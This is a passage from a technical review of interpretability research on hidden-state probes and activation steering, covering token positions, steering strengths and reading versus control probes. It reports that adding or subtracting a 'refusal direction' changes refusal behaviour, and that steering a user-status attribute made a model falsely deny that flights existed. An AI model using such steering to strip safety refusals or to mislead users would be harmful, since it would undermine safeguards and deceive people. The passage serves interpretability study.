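Information can also become harder to read as the reply goes on. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested how well hidden states predict hallucination. The AUROC fell from 0.630 just before the reply to 0.601 four tokens later in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.663 to 0.580 in Pythia-1.4B. When a transferred probe does worse at later tokens, it can be compared with a new probe trained at those tokens. If the new probe does much better, the old direction was the problem, but if it does equally badly, the information has probably faded or is no longer linear.

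### Where steering has to be applied

The clearest apparent failure of transfer comes from the reply inversion task. Zhao and colleagues wanted to steer only the tokens before the question about harm, to change only how the model represented the request. This worked for the harmfulness direction. In Qwen2, adding or subtracting the refusal direction at those tokens had almost no effect, so they applied it to all prompt tokens, including the template region.

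This fits the idea that the model processes refusal only once it has seen the template tokens, but a simpler explanation may be that the refusal direction is unrelated to harm. In that case, applying it to the request shouldn't change the answer to a question about harm, even if it can cause refusals when applied there. A better test would apply the direction to the user's words in an ordinary request and count refusals.

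Zhao and colleagues may have run something close to this test. In their ordinary steering experiment, they describe adding the refusal direction to "all tokens of input instructions", which made Llama 3 refuse every harmless request at the best layer. If those tokens exclude the template region, the direction did transfer to the user's words, at least in Llama 3. Otherwise, the experiment doesn't settle the question.

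Their comparison of directions from different positions has a similar limit. They applied all the directions to the tokens before the question, and the one from the last user token had the strongest effect. Some of its advantage could come from the last user token being more like those tokens than the template tokens are.

Steering strength also complicates such comparisons. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) applied difference-in-means vectors for 100 concepts, such as "C/C++ syntax", at four sets of tokens in a Gemma model and a Llama model. For each set, it looked for the smallest multiple of the vector that made most outputs incoherent.

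| Steered tokens | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

A strength of 5 breaks most outputs when applied throughout the prompt, but the limit at the last prompt token is 10 or 16 times higher. A researcher who uses the same strength in every test could therefore wrongly conclude that steering a single token doesn't work. The limit is the same for one prompt token as for up to 32 output tokens, which is a little surprising, possibly because the output tokens can still attend to an unaltered prompt in both cases. These limits don't measure how well the concept comes through before the output breaks down.

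Steering more tokens doesn't necessarily make the effect more reliable either. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) analyses how steering can reproduce the effect of extra prompt text on attention. Under simplifying assumptions, including a fixed context, adding one vector to existing tokens can match that effect exactly. But each additional steered token can further limit how the hidden state can change without breaking the match. This result is about robustness to changes in the input, so it is compatible with steering all tokens having a stronger effect.

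### Separate probes for reading and for control

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes for reading and steering the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They built a chat interface that showed the model's apparent assumptions about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let users change them. When the researchers set the status to low, for example, the model claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had previously suggested some.

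They trained two sets of logistic probes on the same generated conversations:

- For the reading probes, they added an unfinished chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the hidden state at its last token.
- For the control probes, they took the hidden state at the end of the last user message.

The control test used 30 questions per attribute and steered the model toward opposite values, such as an adolescent and an older adult. GPT-4 then matched each reply to its value, a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

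| Measure | Probes | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success | Control | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Steering success | Reading | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Reading accuracy | Control | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading accuracy | Reading | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

The control probes steered better than the reading probes on all four attributes and were only two or three percentage points less accurate at reading. Across all 120 questions, steering succeeded about 117 times with the control probes and 105 times with the reading probes. Both sets moved the hidden states by the same distance, but Chen and colleagues seem to have chosen the strength and layers for the control probes, which may have given those probes an advantage.

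Their explanation is that the control probes were trained on hidden states in which the model was preparing for many different tasks, while the reading probes were trained on one artificial task. The unfinished sentence also leaves the model about to name the attribute, as the prompt ending in "Emotion:" did in the test of averaging. A direction from that token may partly promote words such as "older", which helps with reading but does little to change advice about hairstyles.

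The control probes also had to transfer. Chen and colleagues estimated them at the end of the user's message but applied them at the last token of the current input, repeating this for each new token until the reply was complete. The probes' high success rate is therefore evidence that a direction found in the user's turn can work in the reply. The reading accuracies don't test transfer, because each reading probe was evaluated at the same position where it was trained.

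The best direction for reading can differ from the best direction for steering, even when both use the same token. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that within each class the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. A good probe should then rely less on the first number. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed within each class, the best probe divides each part of r = (2, 1) by its variance. This gives (0.5, 1) and raises the AUROC from 0.80 with r to 0.84. But adding r moves a state from the harmless average to the harmful one, which no multiple of (0.5, 1) can do.

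Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three instruction-tuned models, using a range of directions between these two extremes. They took every direction from last-token states and compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This can't explain the gap that Chen and colleagues found, since both of their sets were logistic probes. But if a tone probe steers poorly, its direction may be wrong for steering even if it comes from the right token. The difference in means from the same hidden states is an easy alternative to try before changing the readout position.
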